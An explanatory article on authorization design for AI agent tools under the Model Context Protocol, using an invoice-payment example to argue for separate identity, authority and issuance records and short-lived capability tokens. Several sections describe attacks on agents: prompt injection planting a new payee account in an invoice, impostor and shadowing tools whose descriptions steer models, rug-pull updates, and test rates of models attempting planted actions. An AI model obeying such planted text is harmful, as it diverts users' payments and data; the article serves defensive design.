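# Separate identity, authority and credential records for AI tools, and short-lived capability tokens

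## What happens when an AI agent uses a tool, and whose credentials does it use?

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is a program that receives the agent's call and acts on a service, for example by searching a mailbox, querying a database or paying a bill. These services reject requests from unknown callers, so the tool needs a credential, which is data that makes the service accept its requests. In the simplest arrangement, the tool holds one long-lived secret that serves as its name, its permission and its credential.

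An alternative design keeps three separate records. An identity record identifies the tool, its publisher and its version. An authority record holds evidence that someone entitled to permit an action did so, and within what limits. An issuance record shows which credential an issuer created, for whom, on what grounds and when it expires. Instead of the standing secret, the tool gets short-lived, unforgeable capability tokens that name the specific actions they permit. No single standard defines the three records under these names. Engineers assemble the design from older parts, which the sources divide differently.

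Most of this work concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for listing and calling tools. According to the July 2026 release post, MCP's main software kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, though this probably includes a great many automated builds (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The number of tools may be a better sign of MCP's spread. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that counted 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. The current version of the standard dates from 28 July 2026, and the next is scheduled for 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

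### One payment, step by step

Suppose a company's accounts department uses an expense assistant. An employee forwards a supplier's invoice for 180 euros and asks the assistant to pay it.

The assistant runs inside a host, the software that runs the model, shows it the available tools and sends its calls. The host also keeps the conversation: under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a tool server receives only the context it needs and cannot read the rest. For each tool server the host creates one client, a component that talks to that server and no other. The tool server in this case is a payment tool, which could run on the employee's own machine or somewhere on the internet. Behind it stands the service that actually moves money, a payment provider where the company has an account. (In MCP's own vocabulary a "tool" is a single function and a "server" is the program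 that offers it. The difference matters only where one program offers several functions.)

The call then runs as follows, in the order that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) lays down.

1. The host sends the payment tool a `tools/list` message. The reply lists the functions on offer, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the function accepts. Say there is one function, `pay_invoice`, and it takes a payee, an amount, a currency and an invoice number.
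2. The host shows this list to the model, along with the employee's request and the text of the invoice. The model picks `pay_invoice` and fills in the arguments. So far it has produced only structured text, and no money has moved.
3. The host decides whether to go ahead. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that the host display the arguments before sending them. These are recommendations, and a host that skips them still conforms. If nothing stops the call, the host sends a `tools/call` message.
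4. The payment tool checks the arguments, turns them into a request in the format of the provider's own interface, and sends it. The provider pays the supplier. The payment tool reports the result to the host, which hands it to the model, and the model may use it in choosing what to do next.

The `tools/call` message is short. Without the metadata that every request must carry (the protocol version, plus the name and features of the calling software), it would look like this:

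```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "pay_invoice",
    "arguments": {
      "payee": "Example Supplies",
      "amount": "180.00",
      "currency": "EUR",
      "invoice": "2026-0417"
    }
  }
}
```

The message specifies an action and its details, but none of the required fields records who asked for the payment or whether anybody approved it. The payment tool can't get this information from the connection either, because the July 2026 version removed protocol-level sessions and each request is now independent. Anything the tool needs to make its decision must be in the request or in the tool's own records.

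MCP also doesn't apply beyond the payment tool. It governs the messages between host and tool server, while the payment tool's request to the provider follows the provider's rules. Surapani and colleagues point out that the actor choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different entities. They are all different in the invoice case, where the model chose the action, the employee requested the task, the payment tool holds the credential and the provider received the request. Only the payment tool is in contact with the provider, so the provider can learn about the employee or the model only through the payment tool.

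### Authentication, authorization and the OAuth roles

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorization determines whether that party may do what it requests. Surapani and colleagues insist on the distinction because the two can fail separately. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. Usage in the field is looser. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, warns that many terms in digital identity "lack a single, consistent definition", so it is worth checking how a given document uses them.

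Authentication can use a secret, such as a password or an API key, or a public-key signature. To use signatures, the signer keeps a private key and gives out a matching public key. The signer signs a piece of data with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data. The private key never has to leave its owner, whereas a password or an API key is sent to the other side every time someone uses it. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) applies signatures to tools. Someone signs a small description of a tool server offline, the server publishes it, and the host checks the signature against a public key it stored beforehand. If an attacker alters a signed field, the check fails.

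A bearer credential is a secret that works for anyone who holds it, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) gave web developers the standard definition of a bearer token in these terms. Even an ordinary identifier can be a bearer credential. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a shopping tool that creates a basket and returns an identifier for it, which the model must include in later calls. If the tool authenticates its callers, the identifier is just a name, and the tool should check on every call that the caller is allowed to access that basket. Without authentication, anyone who knows the identifier controls the basket.

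An access token is a credential that gives limited access, with a set scope and lifetime. It comes from OAuth, the framework that lets a person give an application access to an account without sharing the password. Before OAuth, people usually gave the application the password itself. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, listed the problems this caused: the application had to store the password, it got far more access than its task required, and the owner could not revoke one application's access without revoking access for all of them.

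OAuth defines four roles. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft that merges the 2012 standard with its later security fixes, illustrates them with a person who wants a financial management service to read her bank transactions.

- The resource owner is whoever can grant the access, here the bank's customer.
- The client is the application that wants access, here the financial management service.
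- The authorization server is the bank's server that authenticates the customer, obtains her approval and issues the access token.
- The resource server is the bank's system that holds the transactions and accepts the token.

In the usual flow, the client sends the customer's browser to the authorization server. She logs in and approves the request there, so the client never receives her password. The browser then returns to the client with a temporary code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client presents the token to the resource server, which checks it and releases the transactions. Hardt and colleagues add that OAuth is an authorization protocol and does not by itself authenticate users; an access token represents what the customer granted, and an application that treats it as proof of her identity is using it outside the standard.

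### Two credentials, either of which someone can steal

A networked payment tool that requires authorization has two OAuth roles: it is a resource server to the host and a client to the payment provider. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) defines the first role and makes the host's client component the OAuth client, which must attach its access token to every HTTP request. The tool needs its own credential to request access from the payment provider. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that if the tool uses OAuth with the provider, the provider's authorization server issues a separate token, and the tool must not forward the one it received from the host.

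So paying the invoice takes two credentials, the host's token for the payment tool and the payment key for the company's account at the provider.

Someone who steals the host's token can call `pay_invoice` with any arguments they choose. Thieves may find such tokens in the host's storage, or in a cache or log on the tool server, and Model Context Protocol notes that the resulting requests look legitimate to the receiving server. But the thief can use only the functions the payment tool offers that token, and any limits built into the tool, such as a maximum amount or a list of known suppliers, still apply.

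Losing the payment key is worse, because a thief can use it to send requests directly to the provider, bypassing the host's confirmation prompt and the tool's checks on its arguments. The thief can then do anything the provider allows that key to do.

Many deployments have no host's token. Authorization is optional in MCP, and when the tool server runs as a local process on the same machine as the host, Model Context Protocol advises against the OAuth procedure and has the server take its credentials from its environment, meaning the settings a program receives when it starts. Smithery, a vendor in the MCP market, gives the example of a tool for GitHub, the code-hosting service. The user pastes a GitHub personal access token into the host's configuration file, and the host passes it to the tool server at start-up. This is easy to set up and may be adequate for one person on one laptop, but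 the only credential involved is the GitHub token, and anyone who can read the configuration file can copy it.

### The company's payment key

In the invoice example, the payment key is a standing API key, a long random string that is all the provider requires to allow actions on the company's account. An administrator generated it on the provider's website two years ago and pasted it into the payment tool's settings. It has no expiry date and covers everything the account can do, so it can be used to pay any amount to any payee as long as the account has funds. It is also a bearer credential.

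Agents often appear to use credentials that are not their own. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 45.6% of organizations run their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identity; the others let agents use credentials that belong to people. These figures come second-hand from an industry source and are less precise than their decimal places suggest, but even with a generous margin of error, shared keys would be far from rare.

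When the request for 180 euros arrives, the provider looks up the key, finds the company's account and pays. Surapani and colleagues argue that it is not enough to ask which credential an agent used, and that one must also ask whose authority the agent exercised, for what task and within what constraints. The key is a random string that contains none of this information, yet the provider has to rely on it alone to answer all three questions.

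The provider infers that the caller is the payment tool because nothing else is supposed to have the key. If a script on a former contractor's laptop had a copy of the key, the provider would identify it as the payment tool too.

The provider treats the payment as permitted since the key can be used to make payments. The request doesn't show who permitted the payment, because it looks the same whether the employee approved this invoice, a different one, or none.

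The key contains no information about who issued it or why, and it has no expiry date, so it works until someone deletes it. The provider's records may show when it was generated.

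## Why keep identity, authority and issuance in separate records?

The company could improve on its payment key with a single credential that states who is calling, who permitted the payment and where the credential came from. These three facts are better kept in separate records because different people know them, they go out of date at different rates, and the company will eventually want to cancel one and leave the others in force.

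The publisher of the payment tool knows which program and version it released, but not which invoices the accounts department has approved. The employee who approves an invoice knows about the approval, but probably doesn't care which version of the tool is running. Only the issuer, the service that checks identity and authority before creating a credential, reliably knows which credentials exist. The three records also change at different rates, since a new version might come out every few weeks, an approval lasts until the supplier is paid, and a token might last five minutes.

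The table below fills in the records for the payment of 180 euros. The names and numbers are illustrative.

| | Identity record | Authority record | Issuance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Which tool is this? | Who permitted this payment, and within what limits? | Which credential exists, and on what grounds? |
| Author | The tool's publisher | The employee who approves the invoice | The issuer |
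| Number | ID-17 | AU-311 | IS-9042 |
| Main fields | Name: Invoice Pay. Publisher: Example Software. Version: 2.3. Hash of the released code. Publisher's signature | Action: pay, once. Payee: Example Supplies. Limit: 180.00 EUR. Invoice: 2026-0417. Basis: company rule that accounts staff may approve up to 500 EUR | Token number. Recipient: ID-17. Grounds: AU-311. Valid at: the payment provider only |
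| Lifetime | Until the publisher or the company withdraws the version | Until payment, or 30 April | 10:02 to 10:07 today |
| Reason to cancel | A flaw or malicious change in version 2.3 | The employee withdraws the approval, or had no right to give it | The token turns up in a log |

(A hash is a short value that a program computes from the code and that changes if the code changes.)

The tool carries the token and presents it, while the issuer keeps a separate issuance record, where an investigator can later look up why the token existed. The issuance record refers to the identity and authority records, and neither refers back. So the employee can approve the invoice before any credential exists, and the issuer can replace a lost token without asking for approval again.

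No standard contains this table. The closest design is in *Provable Authority*, where Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe the payment controls of their own company, ChainIT, but report no measurements. The design has a registration record for what an agent is, a separate grant for what it may do, and a single-use credential for one exact transaction. A permanent log records the credential's issuance and what happens to it afterward. The grant is only evidence, so nobody can spend a copy of it. The separation is not quite complete, because the registration record also lists the agent's permitted tools.

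Other sources divide these functions differently. *SoulAuth* (2026), an identity design for people and long-lived AI programs, separates identity, authentication and authority. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) puts the agent, the party it acts for and its delegated authority into a single identity layer. Surapani and colleagues recommend pairing a stable identity record with short-lived, narrow authority, but they also say a useful identity record should identify the delegated scope. The case for keeping identity, authority and issuance in separate records therefore has to rest on the failures this prevents.

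### What goes wrong when one stands in for another

Even if the provider could verify beyond doubt that a request came from version 2.3 of Invoice Pay, it wouldn't know whether anybody had approved the payment. If it treated the tool's identity as permission, it would also pay every mistaken request that the genuine tool sent. Better identity technology doesn't fix this. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that decentralised identifiers, which let a party prove who it is without relying on one platform's login system, don't by themselves verify legal authority to act, or show that an agent is unmodified since it received its credentials. A user's identity can also be mistaken for permission. Kalyanasundaram, in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* (2026), describes agents that run inside the session of whoever launched them. Such an agent inherits everything the user may do, however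 narrow its task.

The familiar weakness of bearer credentials is that systems treat possession as permission. The obvious risk is theft, which *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists among the threats to agent systems. Even without theft, Blackburn and colleagues point out, a valid signature doesn't settle whether a payment is permitted. The person behind the software may no longer have the same authority, or the software may have signed a different payment from the one that somebody approved. In one of their examples, which doesn't require AI, a company approves an invoice, the beneficiary's account changes afterwards, and the wire goes to the new account.

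Treating a credential as identity mostly causes trouble later, when someone tries to find out what happened. In *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci, Caballero and colleagues compare it to a night club that admits anyone who knows a member's secret code. If a member tells a friend the code, the club can't tell which of them came in, and the member can't end the friend's access without changing the code for both. They call this impersonation, and reserve the word "delegation" for sharing in which the owner can revoke each recipient's access separately and trace each use to the recipient.

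Sharing API keys, which seems to be common among agents, is impersonation in this sense. If the company's payroll script uses the same key as the payment tool, the provider's log shows both as one caller, and deleting the key to stop a bad payment also stops salary payments.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Software that treats identity as permission gives programs what Miller, Yee and Shapiro call "ambient authority" in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens if the right person walks up. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the operating system allows or refuses the request based on the user account the program runs under.

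This is convenient, and it does no harm as long as all of a program's authority comes from one place. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), described what happens when it comes from more than one. His story, which he calls nearly true, comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about use of the programming language to a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the compiler to write to it because the compiler had the license. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

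Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects them. The compiler can't refuse names in other directories, since users have good reasons to send output there. It can't refuse everything in SYSX either, because someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output in it. Refusing the billing file by name leaves the other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct until somebody else granted the licence. Tymshare then added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, but some applications soon needed more than two, and files weren't the only thing that needed protection. The last version of the file-opening rule that Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

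He attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It had the user's authority for the debugging output and its licence's authority for the statistics, but no way to specify which one it was using.

The remedy he favoured is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both designates a resource and permits its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would hand over a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over, so the attack couldn't start and the compiler would need no extra checks. Miller and colleagues make the general point that with an access control list, a list of who may use a resource, a program must name the resource in one system and get its permission from another, whereas a capability combines the two. Rajani,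 Garg and Rezk later proved in a formal model, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that the two kinds of system are fundamentally different, and gave the first formal definition of freedom from confused deputy attacks.

A payment tool with a standing key is in the same position as the compiler. It takes instructions from whoever calls `pay_invoice` but acts with authority given by the administrator who pasted in the key. Suppose an intern is allowed to submit invoices but not approve them. The intern's call reaches the tool, the tool adds the company's key, and the provider pays because the key covers the whole account. Nobody has stolen or forged anything. With separate records, the issuer would look for an authority record for the intern's invoice, find none, and create no token.

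Switching from keys to tokens doesn't automatically fix this. Bucci and colleagues note that a permission covering many resources brings the problem back, because the holder must again name the resource separately from the permission. They advise first deriving a permission for the single resource, then using that one. With a token that allows payments to any supplier, for example, the holder still passes the payee as a separate argument, much like the file name in Hardy's example.

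### Passports, visas and keys without names

Engineers separated permission from identity long before AI tools existed, partly for administrative reasons. An identity certificate ties a name to a public key. *An Internet Attribute Certificate Profile for Authorization* (Farrell, Housley and Turner, 2010) sets rules for using a second document alongside it, the attribute certificate, which contains no key. The attribute certificate lists details such as the holder's role, group or security clearance, and it can point to the holder's identity certificate by issuer and serial number. Farrell and colleagues compare the identity certificate to a passport and the attribute certificate to a visa. A passport identifies its holder, lasts for years and should be hard to get. A different authority usually issues the visa, for a shorter time, and the applicant shows the passport to get it.

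They give two reasons for keeping permissions out of the identity certificate. Permissions usually expire sooner than identities, so a combined certificate lasts only as long as its shortest-lived part. And the issuer of the identity certificate usually has no authority to grant permissions, so it must ask whoever does. Both reasons apply to the invoice case. If the publisher's certificate for Invoice Pay also listed approved payments, Example Software would have to reissue it whenever the accounts department approved a bill, and Example Software has no authority to approve another company's payments.

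Ellison, Frantz and colleagues (1999) went further in *SPKI Certificate Theory*, which describes an experimental certificate system from the 1990s, and questioned whether access decisions should involve names at all. They distinguish three kinds of certificate: one links a name to a key, one links a permission to a name, and one links a permission directly to a key. They prefer the third because a program that controls access has to determine whether the holder of a key may do something, and the spelling of the holder's name almost never settles that. They argue that where a name does matter, it serves as an index into other information. That worked when people mostly dealt with acquaintances, but by the late 1990s a program could easily encounter a keyholder about whom it had no information to look up.

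These precedents support separating identity from authority more strongly than they support keeping a separate issuance record. An attribute certificate contains its issuer, serial number and validity period, and the standard doesn't require a record of why it was issued. A separate issuance record looks more like ordinary bookkeeping, and the permanent credential log in Blackburn and colleagues' system is a closer precedent for it.

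### When a model picks the action

The administrative reasons largely apply to AI tools too, and so does the compiler story. But Hardy's compiler put its output where the user told it to, while an AI tool decides what to do as it reads text from strangers. For example, an expense assistant reads an invoice, which may contain a line telling the assistant that the supplier has a new account number. Planting instructions in content that a model reads as part of its work is called prompt injection.

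The attacker doesn't need an account at the company or permission to call anything. The employee is honest, the tool is genuine and every credential is valid. *Delegation Without Trust* says the agent is authorized but the use is not intended. Surapani and colleagues add that the agent needs permission to read the mailbox, which is also the source of the hostile text. They conclude that a system should treat the model's output as an input to the authorization decision, never as the decision itself.

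Much of the software for building agents doesn't do this by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audits the public source code of LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. The audit looked for a check that runs after the model proposes a call but before the call takes effect, compares the actual argument values with a policy, and blocks the call if the result is unclear. None of the three packages had such a check on by default, though all of them restricted which functions the model could use. (The paper calls this restriction capability gating, where "capability" means a function available to the model, not one of Hardy's unforgeable references.) Checking the form of the arguments doesn't help much, because an attacker's account number has the same form as a supplier's.

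To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a mock merchant system and gave it a fixed model output containing a call to change the merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain executed the call. Because the output was fixed, the demonstration doesn't show how often a real model would produce it, but a companion test of 27 models gives some idea. When planted text presented a forbidden action as necessary for the user's task, cheaper models attempted it in 60% of trials on average and flagship models in 19%. Rates for individual models ranged from zero to 100%. These rates measure attempts in a sandbox, not actual breaches. The audit is also narrower than its title suggests. It covers particular versions and their default settings, developers can add their own checks, and Stripe's remote service may do more than its public code.

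Separate records give a check something to compare the call against, but whether the check catches the planted account number depends on how precise the permission is. If the authority record names the payee's account and the amount, as an approval of one specific invoice could, a check on the arguments can catch the altered payment. If the employee has instead told the assistant to pay any invoice under 500 euros, the attacker's payment fits the permission.

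An agent's access can also grow gradually beyond what people approved. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that someone approved to read a calendar and that later gains access to email or payments because the set of available tools has grown. Nobody deployed new code, and a record of the agent's name and version would look the same. Only a separate list of what people permitted would reveal the change.

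### The cost of more records

Anyone who has administered certificates will object that more records mean more things to get wrong, such as when somebody forgets to withdraw an old version or an approval outlasts the job of the person who gave it. The objection has good technical support. Ellison and colleagues show that when one certificate links a permission to a name and another links the name to a key, an attacker who corrupts either issuer can gain unauthorized access. Farrell and colleagues recommend against chains of attribute certificates, partly because they are complex to administer. Blackburn and colleagues define more than thirty terms, including at least eight kinds of record, before their argument begins.

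Part of the answer is to have permissions refer directly to a key, because the weakness Ellison and colleagues found comes from using a name to link the records. Separation also limits what an attacker gains from corrupting one record. Someone who gets a malicious version of Invoice Pay past the identity check can get tokens only for payments that an employee has approved, which is bad but much better than having the company's standing key. The issuer is the exception, because whoever controls it can create tokens without any approval.

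Merging the records also moves complexity more than it removes it. Ellison and colleagues imagine a firewall protecting a network of US military computers. If the firewall grants access by name, it needs an enormous list of people and their permissions, then a list of who may edit that list, and so on up the hierarchy. If it grants access by authorization certificate, its list needs only one entry, the key of the Secretary of Defense, who delegates to subordinates, who delegate further. Each delegation is a simple act by someone who knows the recipient.

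Hardy reports a similar result from practice. Capability systems at his company were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists, though he was describing his own employer's product. He also warns that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms suffered more from the combined drawbacks than they gained from the combined advantages. That warning applies to a company that puts capability tokens in front of a payment provider with ordinary API keys, because it is building the same kind of mixture.

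The objection probably holds for one person using a read-only tool on one laptop. It is much weaker for a tool that moves money for several people, because someone will have to reconstruct the missing distinctions anyway after the first disputed payment.

### Could a capability system do without identity?

A more radical objection, from people who favor capabilities, is that a service doesn't need to know who is asking if a token proves that the request is authorized. Bucci and colleagues want access control to be based on proof of authorization instead of identity. They are especially doubtful about identities for AI agents, because an agent may exist for only a few seconds, and a clever enough prompt may get it to reveal its private key. They also argue that an agent can't be the responsible party when something goes wrong. Responsibility lies with the person who gave it the task, or perhaps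 with the provider of the model or the tools. They compare this to a car accident, where you care about the driver who hit you and not the serial number of the vehicle.

This seems right for the decision to allow or refuse a single call, but an identity record is useful before and after the call. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists three uses for verifiable agent identifiers: a counterparty can verify whom it is dealing with, an investigator can attribute an action afterwards, and an operator can intervene when a system malfunctions. None of these uses requires the identifier to grant access.

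Capability researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own systems. In *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (2007), Miller, Donnelley and Karp accept that capabilities work on an anonymous bearer basis and that, without an added mechanism, nobody can record who is to blame for an action. They considered this the only existing criticism of capabilities that nobody had refuted. Their protocol, Horton, addresses it by putting small intermediary programs between the parties, without changing the capabilities themselves.

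Say Alice can edit Carol's wiki page and wants to let Bob edit it too. She could pass on her own access, but then Carol would blame Alice for whatever Bob did. Under Horton, Alice's intermediary sends Carol's intermediary a request to create a separate access point for Bob. Carol's intermediary labels it with Bob's identity, which could be a public key, and wraps it so that only Bob can use it. If Bob vandalizes the page, Carol's log shows his label on the edits, and she can shut off his access without affecting Alice's.

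Ellison and colleagues had already noticed that such a label can be cheaper than an identity that controls access. If the name serves only for logs and for punishment after the fact, it has to satisfy lawyers and investigators, and an attacker who corrupts it still can't get in. (Whether the token itself should carry the identity, or only a number that leads to it, is a separate design choice.)

The doubts about short-lived agents also apply less to tools. A payment tool is ordinary software with a publisher, a version and a fairly long life, and it can keep its private key where the model can't access it.

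Suppose Example Software discovers that someone has slipped malicious code into version 2.3 of Invoice Pay. The company blocks identity record ID-17, and the issuer stops creating tokens for that version. A token already in circulation keeps working until it expires or until the component that checks tokens is notified of the block. Authority record AU-311 stays in force, so the issuer can create a token for version 2.4 and the supplier gets its money without a second approval. Kalyanasundaram's list of properties that agents need and existing models lack includes an administrator's ability to suspend or revoke an agent without disrupting its users. In Blackburn and colleagues' design, however, the grant names the registered agent, so a replacement agent would presumably need a new grant. That takes more of the approver's time, but it stops the issuer from applying an old approval to a program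 that the approver never considered.

Blocking an identity works only while a new one is hard to get. Bucci and colleagues warn that a malicious party can start another agent with the same behaviour after a block. A malicious publisher could similarly re-release a blocked tool under a different name.

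## How can a host know which tool it is dealing with?

The company can block version 2.3 of Invoice Pay only if its software can recognize Invoice Pay and tell which version is running. By default, an MCP host can do neither. It learns a tool's name, description and argument schema from the reply to `tools/list`, and whoever runs the tool server writes that reply. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) points out that standard MCP gives the host no way to check any of it, including the publisher's name.

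Better evidence is available, though each kind proves something different.

| Identifier | What a successful check proves | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description sent by the server | Nothing, since any server can send the same text | Everything |
| Web address with a TLS certificate | The host has reached a server that controls this address | Whether the company should use that server |
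| Publisher's signature | The holder of a certain key signed this document or code | Whether the server runs what the publisher signed |
| Hash of the description | The text matches the text that somebody approved | Whether the code behind it has changed |
| Hash of the code | These files match the files that somebody approved | Whether a remote server is running those files |
| Workload identity | A running program meets conditions that an administrator registered | What the program will do next |

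TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, uses certificates that tie a domain name to a public key. A valid certificate is good evidence that the host has reached the address it meant to reach. But as Metere points out, a malicious domain such as `evil.example` can have a valid certificate too. A tool that runs as a local process has no web address, so the host has no certificate to check.

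### Taking a trusted tool's name

Suppose an employee installs a currency converter from an unknown publisher, and its server also offers a function called `pay_invoice`. The host now has two functions with that name, one from Example Software and one from the unknown publisher.

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) describes how Cursor, a code editor that acts as an MCP host, handled this situation. Cursor put the server's name in front of each function's name so the model could tell the two apart. But when making the call, Cursor ignored the prefix and ran whichever function came first in its list, which followed the order of servers in the configuration file. The call could therefore go to the wrong tool even when the model picked the right one. A more careful model wouldn't have prevented this error, though Cursor may have fixed it since.

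A hostile tool can imitate a genuine one without copying its exact name. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, gives the example of a hostile `generate_support_incident` alongside a genuine `create_support_ticket`. An attacker can also use Unicode characters that look like ordinary letters, fill the description with hundreds of search terms, or add a phrase such as "always use this tool first". These tricks work on the model because it chooses tools by how well their names and descriptions seem to fit the task. In *MCPSecBench* (2025), the testers gave a malicious tool almost the same name as a harmless system utility, and all three MCP hosts in the test consistently chose the malicious one. A 100% success rate with one impostor doesn't measure how common such attacks are, but it suggests that the hosts had no defense.

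A hostile tool can also interfere with another tool without copying its name. *MCPXKIT* (2025) treats this as a separate attack, in which one tool's description contains instructions about another, for instance to change an address or add a parameter. (*MCPXKIT* calls this "shadowing", but *MCP-38* uses that word for taking another tool's name.) The currency converter's description might contain an instruction to put the attacker's account number in every call to `pay_invoice`. The model would then call the real Invoice Pay with that number, and any check on Invoice Pay's identity would succeed. To prevent this, the host has to vet the currency converter too, since the model reads every description in the list.

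### Changing a tool after approval

A tool can also be genuine when the employee approves it and change later. Security researchers call this a rug pull. In Bhatt and colleagues' example, a user approves a tool called Daily Wallpaper, which fetches pictures and sets the desktop background. Weeks later its provider, or someone who has broken into the provider's server, adds code that searches the user's documents for financial keywords and uploads the matching files. The server still reports version 1.0, so the host doesn't ask for approval again.

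This works because hosts typically tie an approval to the tool's name and don't recheck the full definition before each call. Metere describes a faster variant, in which the server sends a harmless schema when the host first requests the tool list, then changes it before the call.

ETDI, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, is Bhatt and colleagues' remedy for both impersonation and rug pulls. The provider signs the whole definition, including the name, description, schema, version and required permissions. The host's client component then does the following:

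1. It verifies the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if this fails.
2. If the tool is new, it asks the user to approve it, then stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
3. If the tool comes back with a higher version number, it asks again.
4. If the version number is the same but the hash differs, it logs tampering and asks again.
5. If the version number is lower, it logs a warning and follows local policy.

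The proposal should give the last step more attention. An attacker could offer an old release that has a valid signature but a known flaw, so a sensible policy would usually refuse such a release.

The signature makes it infeasible to forge a definition from Example Software without its private key. It doesn't stop a stranger from signing a lookalike with their own key, so the client needs a reliable way to learn which key belongs to which publisher. Bhatt and colleagues suggest shipping the keys with the host, using a trusted registry, or relying on certificate authorities. In a second version of the design, an identity provider that the client trusts issues OAuth tokens tied to a tool's identifier and version, which also provides a central place to revoke them.

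ETDI deals well with a changed description. I would expect it to do worse against Daily Wallpaper than its designers suggest.

The definition can include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests its backend accepts, so a change to the contract forces a new version. But a tool can start searching the documents folder without a change to its contract. ETDI requires the provider to issue a new version whenever the functionality changes, but in a rug pull the provider may be the attacker. Bhatt and colleagues published code to show that the design is feasible, but report no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how much it slows a call.

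### Binding the code as well

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) extends the hash to the code. Its motivating example is an agent whose certificate covers a code generator and a test runner, and which then adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. Under ordinary identity systems, the certificate stays valid because nothing in it depends on the tools.

Zhou's certificate therefore contains a single hash of the agent's whole set of tools:

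H = SHA-256(sorted list of [tool name, version, tool hash, permissions])

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Before the agent gets access to anything, a verifier checks the certificate's chain of signatures, recomputes H from the current tools, and compares it with the value in the certificate. If somebody has added a tool, or replaced a tool's code while keeping its name and version, the values differ and the verifier refuses access. Ordinary conversation doesn't affect H, so the agent can take new instructions without a new certificate.

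The checks take little time. Hashing a set of 10 tools took 5.1 microseconds, and hashing a set of 100 took 51.6 microseconds. All the checks together, including an entry in a tamper-evident log, added about 0.62 milliseconds to an MCP call, which typically takes 50 to 500 milliseconds. Zhou staged seven attacks on a group of five agents that made real calls to Claude models. The system detected all seven, including an added tool and a tool with replaced code, while OAuth alone and ordinary execution traces detected none. It raised no false alarms in 90 runs without an attack, covering 630 tool calls, though with so few runs the true rate could still be around 3%.

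These results mostly confirm that the software makes the comparison it should, because a changed file practically always produces a different SHA-256 hash, Zhou designed both the attacks and the defense, and OAuth wasn't designed to detect replaced code. Getting the right input for the hash is harder. Zhou hashes the source code of open-source tools, but only the public descriptor (the name, version and API schema) of closed-source ones. Zhou acknowledges that a provider could change a closed-source tool's implementation without changing its descriptor. If Example Software keeps its code private, the company can check only the descriptor.

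Zhou suggests catching such changes by rerunning the agent's model on recorded inputs and comparing the outputs. How well this works depends heavily on the model. On a scale where 1 means identical text, repeated runs of the same model scored from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 down to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5.

Human review may be a bigger burden than computation. Zhou estimates that an agent with 10 tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year, and calls this negligible at under 100 microseconds each. But the design also requires a person or organization to reauthorize every change, and ten careful reviews a week is a lot of work. To reduce that work, Zhou lets a certificate accept a range of versions, such as any release of a search tool from 2.0 up to 3.0. This weakens the protection, since a malicious update could fall within the range.

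### Identifying the program that is running

A hash of some files doesn't prove that a server is running those files. Workload identity comes closer to proving what the server is running, because it starts from the running program. A workload is software that runs for a specific purpose, such as a payment tool on a company server. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming workloads, and SPIRE is software that implements it.

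SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a check in two stages. Every machine runs a helper program, which SPIRE calls an agent, though it has nothing to do with AI. In the first stage, the helper proves which machine it is on, for example by sending a central server an identity document from the cloud provider, which the server confirms with that provider. In the second stage, the payment tool requests an identity from the helper. The helper gets details of the requesting process from the operating system, such as its user account and the location of its program file. If these match the conditions that an administrator registered for Invoice Pay, the helper gives the tool a signed identity document. The tool doesn't need a password to get this document, so nobody has to paste one into a configuration file.

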